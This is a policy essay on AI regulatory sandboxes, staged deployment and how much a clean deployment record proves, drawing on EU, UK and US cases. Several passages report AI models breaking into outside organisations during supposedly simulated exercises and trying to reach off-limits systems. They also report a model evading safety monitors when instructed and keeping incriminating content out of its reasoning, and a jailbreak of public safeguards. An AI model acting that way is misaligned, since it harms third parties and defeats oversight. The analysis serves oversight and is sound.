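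The main concession, in Article 57(12) of the AI Act (reproduced by activeMind.legal), is that authorities may not fine a participant for breaking the Act if it keeps to the plan and follows their guidance in good faith. The same protection covers other laws, such as data protection law, if the authority responsible for them took an active part in the supervision and gave guidance. The company is still liable for damage to third parties, so if the software leaked pupils' essays, their families could sue even if the company were protected from fines.

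The relief from AI Act fines protects the company less than it seems to, because most of the Act's duties begin only when a product goes on the market. Data protection law applies as soon as the company uses a real pupil's essay, so protection from fines matters more there. But it is doubtful whether the AI Act can stop a data protection authority from using its powers under a different law.

Article 59 goes further and relaxes a rule, letting participants reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose. They may do this only if the system serves a substantial public interest, in an area such as health, energy or public services, and anonymous or synthetic data would not be good enough.

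The exit report can help with the conformity assessment, the check before sale that a high-risk product meets the Act's requirements. Authorities and independent assessors must take the report "positively into account" and speed up the procedure to a reasonable extent, but they don't have to presume that the product complies.

For most high-risk products, the company does the conformity assessment itself, so a sandbox may be the only place where an official examines the product before it goes on sale. For such a company, joining a sandbox makes pre-market review more demanding, even though it removes the threat of some fines.

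Outsiders may never see a sandbox's results, because an exit report becomes public only if the company and the authority both agree, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 57*. A company with a bad report has little reason to agree.

### Testing on real people outside a sandbox

The Act's exemption for testing before market, Article 2(8), does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The essay company can run its software on old essays in its office without asking the AI regulator. To mark current pupils' work in their schools, it must meet the conditions of Article 57, inside a sandbox, or Article 60, outside one. If it meets them, the test does not count as a market launch under the Act, and the company can postpone the conformity assessment. Recital 25, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, confirms that the research exemption leaves the rules for sandboxes and real-world tests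 in force.

The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary test of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check compliance. The summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models fit this definition poorly, because they happened during exercises that were supposed to stay inside a simulation. That helps the companies, but it would be odd to require permission for a planned trial in 12 schools and not for a faulty hacking test that reached real companies.

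The Future of Life Institute's *Article 60* lists the current conditions for a test outside a sandbox. The company submits a plan to the market surveillance authority, the body that polices products on sale. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the company can go ahead, unless national law requires explicit approval. The FDA uses a similar default before the first human trial of a drug. The test can last six months, and the company can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why.

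Participants must give informed consent. Springlex's *Article 61* (2024) lists what the company must tell them first, including the test's purpose, its expected length and any inconvenience. They can leave at any time without giving a reason and have their data deleted. Police forces can test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but then the test must not have any negative effect on the people involved.

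Qualified staff must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The company must report serious incidents and fix the problem immediately or stop the test. Inspectors can arrive unannounced.

| | Test in the company's office | Real-world test in a sandbox | Real-world test outside a sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission under the AI Act | None needed | A plan agreed with the authority | Approval, or 30 days' silence where national law allows |
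| Time limit | None | Set for each project | Six months, plus six |
| Consent under the AI Act | Not required | Required for high-risk systems | Required, except for some police tests |
| Advice from officials | None | Yes | None required |
| Record of the results | None required | Exit report | Final outcome sent to the authority |

A company that thinks its product is nearly ready will often prefer the last route because it is quicker. Regulators learn less from it, since nobody has to write an exit report or an annual summary of lessons.

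### A later deadline and few working sandboxes

Every member state was supposed to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before the original deadline, which most countries would have missed.

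Only Spain had a working AI Act sandbox, with 12 high-risk systems, according to an August 2025 count cited in *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026). Five countries were setting one up, four had said they would, and 16 had announced no plans. Some of these countries have probably made progress since then. The detailed EU rules for running sandboxes were still a draft when the European Data Protection Supervisor, the watchdog for EU institutions, commented on them in March (EDPS, 2026).

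The new deadline leaves little time for the companies that sandboxes are meant to help. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk uses such as essay marking take effect on 2 December 2027. If a sandbox opens on the last permitted day and its operators take the full three months to answer an application, the company has one month to test before it must comply. The rules for AI built into regulated products take effect in August 2028.

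The same regulation allows more testing outside sandboxes. Article 60 used to cover only the listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and education, and now also covers AI in many products with their own EU safety laws. A new Article 60a lets member states permit tests of AI in another group of products, including cars and aircraft. Companies therefore have more ways to test outside a sandbox, while countries are getting more time to build one.

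Marcelin also warns that companies may seek out the least strict sandbox, since some countries will have more staff and money than others. Article 58 could make this worse because it calls for every member state to recognise participation in any other's sandbox, with the same legal effects. A report from an understaffed authority would then carry as much formal weight as one from Spain.

On 4 December 2026, EU member states agreed on common principles for sandboxes in all fields, which allow temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026). The principles are not binding, but Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the Commission's original proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

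### What the AI Airlock tested

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs a sandbox for AI medical devices called the AI Airlock. It gives companies expert advice and a chance to show the regulator where its rules fit AI badly. Companies still need approval for their devices, as MHRA said when it announced the first participants.

The pilot ran from April 2024 to March 2025. It tested four technologies, including software to help doctors plan cancer treatment and a tool that monitors how well AI performs in hospitals, according to an MHRA press release (2025). A fifth product, which predicted risks for patients with a chronic lung disease, dropped out (MHRA's *AI Airlock pilot cohort*).

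The agency received another 51 applications for the second phase and chose seven. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes the products and the questions they raised. TORTUS listens to a consultation and writes the notes, and the agency wanted to know when such a tool starts to influence the diagnosis. Numan's weight-loss assistant raised the question of when wellness advice becomes medical treatment. NHS England brought a tool that summarises patients' records when they leave hospital, and Eye2Gene helps to identify genetic eye diseases. Numan and Eye2Gene took part only in simulations.

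Some of the findings suggest limits on what a test before release can establish. Controlled tests did not adequately represent how devices perform in real use. Without active guardrails, systems based on language models could start doing things outside their intended purpose even though nobody had changed the product. People also tend to check an accurate system less carefully as they get used to it, so human oversight that works in a short trial may not last.

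This last finding matters for the essay software. If the software makes a serious error on 2% of essays and teachers catch 90% of these errors during the trial, 0.2% of pupils would get a badly wrong mark. If teachers catch only half after a year of regular use, the figure would rise to 1%, even though the software has not changed.

The Airlock's tests were not independent. The companies ran all the tests and analysed the results, while the agency helped to shape the questions and advised on methods (MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*). The pilot also worked to tight timetables, and the agency describes the results as a snapshot of a longer process of validation (MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025)). These limits are acceptable in a programme meant mainly to improve guidance, but they would be serious if a regulator used the results to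 approve a device.

### Waiving rules under the SANDBOX Act

The SANDBOX Act, which the Republican senator Ted Cruz introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, would let a company ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to waive or modify federal regulations that hinder an AI product. The company would have to describe the benefits and risks and say how it would reduce the risks.

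The agency that enforces the rule would normally have 90 days to decide, and OSTP could treat silence as a lack of objection. If the agency refused, the company could appeal to OSTP's director, who could overrule it. A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it four times, for ten years in total. Participants would have to report harmful incidents within 72 hours. OSTP would also tell Congress each year which rules it thought should change permanently.

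There is a reasonable case for waivers because many rules predate modern AI and may require steps that no longer protect anyone. A trial without such a step is a good way to find out whether it is still needed. The consumer group Public Citizen objects that the bill would turn the public into test subjects. Whether this objection is fair depends on what replaces the waived rule.

Suppose an airline wants image-recognition software to replace a second mechanic's inspection of certain parts. One version of the waiver lets it drop the inspection if it reports any accident within 72 hours. Another lets it drop four out of five inspections, chosen at random, and only for parts whose failure would not endanger the aircraft. If the software wrongly passes one part in 100, a mechanic who inspects 200 of the first 1,000 parts has an 87% chance of finding at least one of its mistakes. Under the first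 version, the airline might not learn of the fault until a part failed.

Both versions waive the same rule, but only the one with random inspections adds supervision that can find a fault before it causes harm. A regulator should be able to say what each waived duty protected against and which condition of the trial now provides that protection. If it can't, the programme is just deregulation for up to ten years, which is a long time in AI.

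The EU's sandboxes mostly have the opposite problem of adding supervision while offering little in return, since the law requires so little before a product goes on the market. France's data protection authority calls its programme a "sandbox" rather than a "regulatory sandbox" because participants get no relief from the law. Companies may still join for the advice, but according to a World Bank study that Marcelin cites, extra paperwork and a shortage of staff can outweigh the benefits.

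### What the outcome studies measured

The best evidence about results comes from the FCA's sandbox in the UK, and it mostly concerns commercial outcomes. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) covers the first two groups of companies. The FCA received 146 applications and accepted 50, and 41 of these companies went on to run tests. About 90% of the companies that finished testing in the first group were moving toward a wider launch, and at least 40% had received investment during or after their tests. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear how many would have done so without the sandbox.

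*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) compares companies that had entered the FCA's sandbox with companies that joined in later groups. This deals with part of the selection problem, because the FCA judged both good enough to admit. The paper also compares participants with similar companies that never joined. After entry, companies raised about 15% more capital, and their chance of raising any rose by about 50%. Participants were also more likely to survive and filed more patents.

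This is good evidence that the sandbox helped companies grow. Investors may have known more about a company after the regulator had examined it, or worried less about its legal position. But the study did not measure whether customers lost less money or were defrauded less often. A sandbox that approved every applicant could also raise investment, at least until investors learned that it rejected no one.

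The evaluation of the Airlock doesn't fill this gap. The research agency Woodnewton found that participants and other stakeholders were very satisfied with the methods, the quality of the workshops and the openness of the discussions, but wanted the Airlock to produce clearer guidance. Companies might be just as satisfied with a regulator that was too easy on them.

A study of safety would have to follow sandboxed products after release and compare their serious failures with those of similar products that had not been through a sandbox. Present sandboxes are far too small for such a study. Suppose 30% of comparable products have a serious problem in their first year and a sandbox cuts this to 15%. With seven products in each group, about two would be expected to fail in one group and one in the other, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A study would need about 120 products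 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If all 27 EU countries ran sandboxes the size of Spain's, they would have 324 products in total, so a study would be possible if the authorities recorded failures in the same way.

Self-selection would also bias a simple comparison. Suppose 80 products are safe and 20 are dangerous, and half of the safe ones join a sandbox but only a tenth of the dangerous ones do, because their makers don't want officials looking at them. Then about 5% of the products in the sandbox are dangerous, compared with 20% overall, before officials have done anything. Regulators can add to this bias by picking applicants who are likely to succeed. The Airlock's pilot was less prone to this because it required products to be novel and to raise a regulatory problem, though its criteria also favored problems that were ready to test. When there are more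 suitable applicants than places, a regulator could choose among them by lottery, which would create a fair comparison group with little extra work.

### When a sandbox can replace a gate

In a staged review, a sandbox comes between the developer's own tests and release. It can supply evidence that tests in an office can't, such as how teachers react when the software disagrees with them. The reviewer who decides on release can then ask for fewer new tests.

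A sandbox can replace pre-deployment review only if the test conditions match those of release. The company would have to sell the same version, to similar users, with the same tools and the same human checks. Suppose teachers in a trial of essay-marking software still mark every essay themselves. If schools then buy the software so that teachers can stop marking, the trial hasn't tested the way schools will use it. California addresses the same problem in its permits for driverless cars by treating tests with and without a human driver as separate stages.

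Even a well-matched trial can miss rare harms, as drug trials do. If none of the 600 pupils gets a disastrously wrong mark, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 200. At that rate, 2,500 pupils would get such a mark if 500,000 used the software. This may be acceptable for essays, because a school can correct a mark on appeal. A product whose mistakes are permanent would still need other evidence before release.

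Officials who run a sandbox are badly placed to decide later whether a product can be released. After a year of helping a company fix its product, they will naturally want it to succeed, and they may come to depend on the company to explain how the product works. Under the AI Act, the authority that advises a company in the sandbox may well be the one that later enforces the rules on its product. Separate staff should make the release decision, with access to the raw results as well as the exit report. Publishing the reports with trade secrets removed would let outsiders check whether the authority was too lenient.

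General-purpose models are the worst fit for sandboxes. A sandbox works by confining harm to people who have agreed to take part and ensuring that someone can reverse the system's decisions. The essay software can meet both conditions, but a frontier model with internet access may meet neither. The organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not consented, and nobody can reverse the theft of a model's weights. Testing a system "for its intended purpose" also means little when the model is general-purpose.

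The amended AI Act lets the EU's AI Office open its own sandbox for products that developers build on their own general-purpose models, with priority for smaller companies. This could work for a narrow product, such as an assistant that helps people fill in tax forms. Officials could limit what the assistant can access and compare its answers with those of a tax adviser. But they would learn little from this test about whether the underlying model could help someone attack a power grid.

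For a model with dangerous capabilities, the strictest checks would have to come before the sandbox opens. The developer would need to show that the weights are secure, that the test environment is isolated, and that someone can stop the model quickly. Relief from fines should depend on keeping those protections in place, because people outside the sandbox have not agreed to relax the rules.

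## What staged deployment can and cannot show

In a staged deployment, the developer learns from each group of users before admitting the next. This may justify requiring weaker evidence before the first release, but whether that is safe depends on how much the first group's experience reveals about everyone else's.

The process has five steps:

1. Choose the first users, such as companies that maintain important software.
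2. Limit what they can do, for instance by capping the number of requests or withholding some tools.
3. Monitor their use and give them a way to report problems.
4. Compare the results with criteria that the developer wrote down beforehand.
5. Expand access, keep it as it is, or withdraw the model.

In its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, academics and civil society groups, similarly advises trying frontier models in limited, experimental environments before considering full deployment. The guidance also distinguishes three ways to pull back a model: restricting it to fewer uses, suspending it during repairs, and retiring it for good. It calls this kind of iteration an "emerging and less-explored guardrail".

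Developers can easily neglect the fourth step. OpenAI gave only a few testers full access to the hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September 2026. According to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026), the company would widen access once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration" and could help defenders while reducing the potential for misuse. Almost any result could meet that standard. A more useful rule would delay expansion if monitoring missed more than one in 20 mock attacks.

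### Four ways to expand access

| What changes | Example | What the earlier stage reveals about the next | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users | From 1,000 customers to a million on the same terms | A lot, if the new customers resemble the old ones | Yes |
| Vetting | From known security companies to anyone with an email address | Little about the people vetting kept out | Yes |
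| Safeguards | Security researchers get the model without its cyber filters | Little about the requests the filters used to block | Yes, but users keep whatever they have already made |
| Weights | Anyone can download a model that used to run only on the developer's servers | Little about the versions other people will make | No |

A clean record among 1,000 ordinary customers is reasonable evidence about the next 10,000, but poor evidence about what a criminal would do with the filters off. Companies also sometimes stage releases for reasons unrelated to safety. For example, Anthropic added Claude Fable 5 to its subscription plans gradually because it expected more demand than it could reliably serve.

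### GPT-2

The term "staged release" goes back to GPT-2, an early language model whose weights OpenAI published in steps during 2019. The smallest version, with 124 million parameters, came out in February. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, came out in November. In May, OpenAI also published samples of text from all four versions to help people and software learn to recognise machine-written text and researchers study the models' biases. Outsiders could examine the largest model's writing six months before they could run it.

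OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 by capability rather than by number of users, since anyone could download the small version from the first day. It could not take back a version it had published, but it could still withhold the larger ones. This approach works if problems with a small model give warning of problems with a larger one, but not if a dangerous ability appears only in the largest. Developers now mostly stage access to a single hosted model, so the first users often get its full capability.

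### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it lacked safeguards it considered strong enough for public use. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that in early June the company expanded Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders, from about 50 organisations. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026) reports that about 150 organisations received the preview. Anthropic released a public model of the same class on 9 June, less than three months after the preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

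The classifiers on this public version, Fable 5, screen for requests that involve hacking, biology or chemistry, or that aim to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. Anthropic reported that the classifiers passed requests to an older model in fewer than 5% of sessions. Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5, the same model without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic also planned a separate programme to give selected biologists the model without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber ones. Staging access this way is sensible because a virologist who has passed a background check doesn't need help with hacking.

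The months with Glasswing seem to have provided little direct evidence about whether the public version was safe. The partners were trusted organisations using a model without the public safeguards, whereas the public would include attackers trying to bypass those safeguards. Most of the relevant evidence came from adversarial testing. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak (one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour). However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief test. The limited release was still valuable because it gave Anthropic time to build safeguards and defenders time to fix their software.

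Anthropic learned more from the public release. Within three days it had to deal with the Amazon jailbreak. Anthropic considers the jailbreak minor because it unlocked only routine defensive work that the classifiers block as a precaution. The company also found it was blocking too many harmless requests, and later changed the biology safeguards to substantially reduce these errors.

The split continues with the versions released in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply for Mythos through two recently expanded verification programmes. In June, Anthropic required all traffic on these models to be stored for 30 days so that it could find attacks spread over many requests. But according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, eligible customers can now use the model without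 any storage until a system for monitoring data on their own servers is ready. Until then, Anthropic presumably cannot search those customers' past sessions for an attack it missed.

### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

OpenAI began piloting what it called trusted access in February 2026. By April it was focusing less on restricting what its models could do and more on checking who used them, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

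OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access that the company introduced in August. Daybreak Blue, meant for most defenders, removes the filters around a general-purpose model. Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for security research, including finding and exploiting unknown flaws. Participants must verify their identity, accept monitoring, keep to approved uses and sign legal declarations. From September, individuals also had to protect their accounts with hardware security keys. The earlier trusted-access rules barred participants from extending their access to customers or other outsiders.

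OpenAI measured how often each option completed a set of advanced hacking requests:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests because the model itself still refused them. Nearly all the increase came with Red. A year without incidents on Blue would therefore show very little about what might happen on Red, even if the same people used both.

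OpenAI learned from security researchers that the older cyber model refused too much legitimate work, and trained the newer one to refuse less. This example shows that developers using staged deployment hear much more about false rejections than about false approvals, because researchers complain when their requests are blocked, while criminals don't report the requests that succeed. This feedback tends to push developers toward looser safeguards. They can partly correct for this by paying outsiders to attack the model throughout each stage.

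### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that every use of a model has the same small chance p of causing a serious incident, independently of the others. The chance of n uses without an incident is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, we can ask which value of p would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the rate, and the same formula applied to the drug trials and test drives above.

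| Uses without an incident | Highest plausible rate | Incidents at that rate in the next 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
| 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 3 |

A million uses without a serious incident are still consistent with about 300 serious incidents in the next hundred million, though the true number may well be zero. Whether 300 would be acceptable depends on what counts as serious. A company could not tolerate 300 attacks on hospitals, though it might tolerate 300 deleted files.

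Smaller steps help. If the developer first expands from 1 million to 10 million uses, a rate of 3 in a million would produce about 27 incidents in the 9 million new uses, so the developer would almost certainly discover the problem before expanding further. Stopping after the first one or two incidents may also prevent most of the others.

The longer a developer takes to notice incidents, the more of them happen before it stops the deployment. If 3 in a million uses cause an incident and there are 10 million uses a day, there are 30 incidents a day, or 210 if the developer takes a week to notice the first one. With a cap of 100,000 uses a day, there would be about two in the same week. Forlini reports a delay this long at OpenAI, which did not know about its models' break-in at Hugging Face until a week after it occurred.

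#### When the formula fails

The formula is valid only if the developer notices every incident. If monitoring detects only one in ten, a million uses with no detected incident are consistent with a rate of 30 incidents per million uses, or 3,000 in the next hundred million. Developers can estimate the detection rate by running mock attacks, but models may be getting harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor, and includes less incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. These findings come largely from tests where OpenAI asked for the evasion, so they don't show that Astra evades monitors without being told to.

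Uses by the same organisation are also not independent when the danger comes from the user. If 150 organisations make a million requests without misusing the model, the relevant sample size is only 150. The upper bound on the share of organisations that would misuse it is then 3/150, or 2%. This bound applies only to organisations like these 150, which the developer selected because it trusted them.

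An attacker who finds a jailbreak during a small, closely watched trial also has good reason to save it until the model has millions of users, when the attack will be harder to spot and the developer more reluctant to withdraw the model. If attackers wait, the chance of an incident per use rises after the expansion, and no number of incident-free uses during the trial can rule this out. Adversarial testers are more informative here than ordinary users because the developer pays them to report what they find.

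Other harms take time to appear. A coding agent might introduce a security flaw that nobody exploits for months. Suppose a trial has a million uses spread evenly over 60 days, and a typical harm takes 45 days to become visible. Only the 250,000 uses in the first 15 days leave enough time for a harm to appear before the trial ends, so the upper bound is 12 in a million instead of 3. If the harm takes 90 days to appear, the trial provides no evidence about it.

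Finally, some harms appear only at scale. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 flaws in the kernel, or core, of a single popular operating system. The kernel's maintainers may cope with reports from one company, but if thousands of users each send hundreds, they could miss the most urgent ones, even if every user acts responsibly. A trial with 50 organisations cannot reveal this problem because the harm from each use depends on how many other people are using the model.

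### Is staging still useful when other safeguards are good?

Staged deployment may be unnecessary if a developer has tests that reliably bring out dangerous abilities, a safety margin in case those tests miss something, models that strongly resist jailbreaks, and effective monitoring. Staged deployment also matters less when a new model is only slightly more capable than models already available.

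Suppose 10% of new models have a serious fault. If testing before release catches 95% of these faults, only 0.5% of models reach their first users with one. If testing catches half, the figure is 5%, leaving ten times as many faults to be found during staging. Staging is therefore most valuable when reviews before release are poor. However, a developer that is bad at testing may also be bad at monitoring. A small first group would still limit the damage, but the developer would learn little from it and might expand access anyway.

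Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 safety measures. One was deploying powerful models in stages, starting with few users and applications and expanding as rigorous monitoring increases confidence. At least 91% of the experts considered each measure technically feasible. The paper identifies eight priority measures, based on how strongly the experts agreed that each would work and how often they included it in their preferred combinations. These eight include risk assessments before deployment, which 70–86% thought effective depending on the type of risk, and independent audits before deployment (62–87%), but not staged deployment.

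Staging's absence from the top eight measures suggests that the experts would keep strong review before release and add staging to it. They may still have thought staging was useful, since a measure could do fairly well and miss the top eight. The survey also asked about measures that it assumed were legally required and well executed, and fewer than 8% of the experts came from industry. Another priority measure, sharing information about safety incidents (70–91%), would make staging more useful, because other developers could then learn from problems that one developer's first users encountered.

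### Publishing the weights

The last possible stage is to let anyone download the model. Staged access through the developer's own servers can be useful preparation, and the definition Uuk and colleagues used requires it before open release. Staged access can show what people want to use the model for and which ordinary faults they run into.

Users of a hosted model get it with its safeguards in place, while people who download the weights can remove the safeguards. Even after a year of safe hosted use, a reviewer therefore needs to test the model without its safeguards before the developer publishes the weights, including after an attempt to retrain it for harmful work.

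A developer that finds a serious fault after releasing a model's weights can publish a corrected version, but people can keep using the old one. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from Partnership on AI, warns that developers will in effect be unable to decommission the systems that others build from released weights. Being able to withdraw a model can justify accepting more risk, but that justification no longer applies once the weights are released. This final expansion therefore needs a stricter review than the earlier stages, however well they went.

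### When staging justifies an easier first gate

Staged deployment moves some of the evidence-gathering past the first release. That can justify an easier first gate, but only if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. **Is there a firm cap on exposure?** It should limit what the model can reach and whether users can pass on their access, as well as how many users there are.
2. **Will monitoring reveal a serious incident before the next expansion?** The stage has to last longer than the harm takes to appear and the developer takes to notice it.
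3. **Can the developer withdraw the model in time, and will that stop the harm?** It should also have committed to the results that would make it do so.

If any answer is no, the developer should have the missing evidence before the first release. Otherwise the reviewer is relying on a promise to test later, and drug companies have often been slow to keep such promises.

The first release of Astra is a good test of the checklist because OpenAI considers Astra its first model with a "Critical" level of hacking ability. A few testers who protect important infrastructure, including the US government, got its full cyber capabilities. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model went first to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak and that OpenAI planned to offer it to paying customers and developers "in the coming days".

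| Question | Full cyber capabilities, for selected testers | Version with safeguards, for paying customers |
|---|---|---|
| Is exposure capped? | Partly: there are few testers, but the model could attack systems far outside the group | Only for a few days |
| Will monitoring work in time? | Partly: OpenAI monitors all external use that involves tools, but Astra can sometimes evade monitors when told to | Doubtful: the first stage was too short for slow or hidden harms |
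| Will withdrawal stop the harm? | Partly: OpenAI can end access, but cannot recall an exploit that someone has already made | The same |

By these answers, the small first group justified leaving some questions open, such as how often Astra would refuse legitimate security work, but not whether the model would attack outside systems or help criminals do so. OpenAI did substantial work on the latter two questions beforehand. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes several weeks of delay while the company strengthened and tested protections. In one test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to get into off-limits systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rightly cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

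TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that even the short delay for paying customers frustrated users, and that Sam Altman apologised. But a delay of a few days was too short to provide much evidence. If Astra had caused an incident on its first day and OpenAI had again needed a week to notice, paying customers could have had the model before anyone knew. OpenAI has improved its monitoring since the Hugging Face break-in, so it might have noticed sooner. A reviewer should still have treated the first release and the wider one as a single gate, and required the evidence for both before the first tester got access.

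## Should strictness depend on how mature the evidence is?

A reviewer can tell a developer to supply missing evidence before release, but for some risks nobody yet knows how to produce it. Much of the evidence about models escaping human control, for example, comes from laboratory experiments and theory, whereas researchers can measure hacking ability fairly well. Some people therefore want the strictness of review to depend on how mature the evidence is, meaning how far it has moved from conjecture and laboratory tests to replicated results and experience from real-world use.

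Tying strictness to the maturity of the evidence can mean two things. One proposal is that developers should supply stronger evidence of safety as a model nears release. The other is that governments should impose stricter rules only as evidence of harm accumulates. The first puts the burden of proof on developers and the second puts it on governments, so when the evidence is weak, a model would be held back under the first proposal but allowed through under the second.

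The risk from biological weapons is a good example. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests were not enough to argue strongly that it was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous.

If the developer of a model like this has to prove that it is safe before release, the developer must add safeguards or withhold the model, whereas if the government has to wait for proof of harm, the developer can release it without added safeguards. Anthropic chose to apply its stricter safeguards as a precaution. A government that promises to "scale review to the evidence" should say which of the two proposals it means, because they lead to opposite decisions in this case.

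### How engineers grade maturity

NASA grades new technology by "readiness levels", and Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*, adapted the idea to machine learning. Their scale runs from 0, for a theoretical idea, to 9, for a system in use. A project has to pass a review to move up a level, and both the reviewers and their criteria change along the way. These are some of the levels:

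| Level | What exists | Who reviews it | What they look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | An idea and some mathematics | The head of the research team | Valid reasoning, and something new or useful |
| 1 | Small experiments on sample or artificial data | The research team | Scientific rigour |
| 3 | A prototype | Engineers and applied researchers join | Sound software and documentation |
| 8 | The final system, working under expected conditions | Representatives of everyone with a stake in it | Proof that it meets every requirement |
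| 9 | The system in use | Its owners and other stakeholders, at regular intervals | Declining performance or other problems |

The early levels are deliberately lenient. At level 1, Lavin and colleagues discourage full software testing because researchers need to work quickly. Real data become essential at level 4, and the level 6 review must cover legal compliance.

Projects can also move down. Any change to part of a deployed system sends it back to level 7 or lower, where engineers test how the parts work together. A system's level is the level of its least mature part. AI reviewers could usefully copy this rule, so that excellent evidence about a model's hacking ability doesn't compensate for poor evidence about whether it obeys instructions.

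One of the paper's examples is a tool that helps specialists examine images of brain tissue for cancer. At level 4, it classified the five main types of brain cancer with more than 97% accuracy. But according to its record, the images must come from exactly the same sensors as the training images, a human expert must take part, and nobody has validated the tool for other diseases. If a hospital buys a different scanner, the 97% figure may no longer hold. Evidence is therefore mature only for a particular use, which makes a general-purpose model hard to grade.

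Readiness levels fit the proposal to demand more proof as release approaches. They mostly measure whether a technology works, so they are little help to a government judging how dangerous it is. A model at level 4 could already be worth stealing. Evidence of harm needs its own grade for each risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the evidence as robust for some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media, but says that work on others relies on modelling, controlled experiments and theoretical analysis.

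### The case for waiting until more is known

In 2024, several members of Congress from California opposed SB 1047, a state AI safety bill, partly because they saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers wrote that year that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, collect these statements to argue against them, but there is a reasonable case for them.

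Tests can be poor predictors of how a model will behave in use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) studied four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. It looked at kinds of forbidden content that became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next. Even though these were finished models, OpenAI's usual test predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The test was a set of prompts that had caused trouble before. A rule that blocked a release whenever this test predicted a deterioration would make a lot of mistakes.

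A rule can also lock in the wrong measure. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found many harmlessness benchmarks mostly reflected a model's general capability. A law requiring a minimum score on one of them would have favoured the most capable models, whether or not they were safe.

The burden of a rule should also depend partly on what people know about the risk. EU law already requires evaluations to be proportionate. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, goes further and argues that governments should add new rules only when they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. If, hypothetically, novices completed 30% of a dangerous laboratory task with a model's help and 28% with a search engine, restricting the model would prevent very little harm, even if the 30% looks alarming by itself.

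A government that starts with light rules can still require tests before release, collect incident reports and protect independent researchers from legal threats. It then learns which risks deserve stricter rules. Bommasani and his co-authors called for a registry, red-teaming, incident reporting and monitoring, but Casper and colleagues complain that Bommasani's group gave regulators no particular role in any of these.

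### The case against waiting

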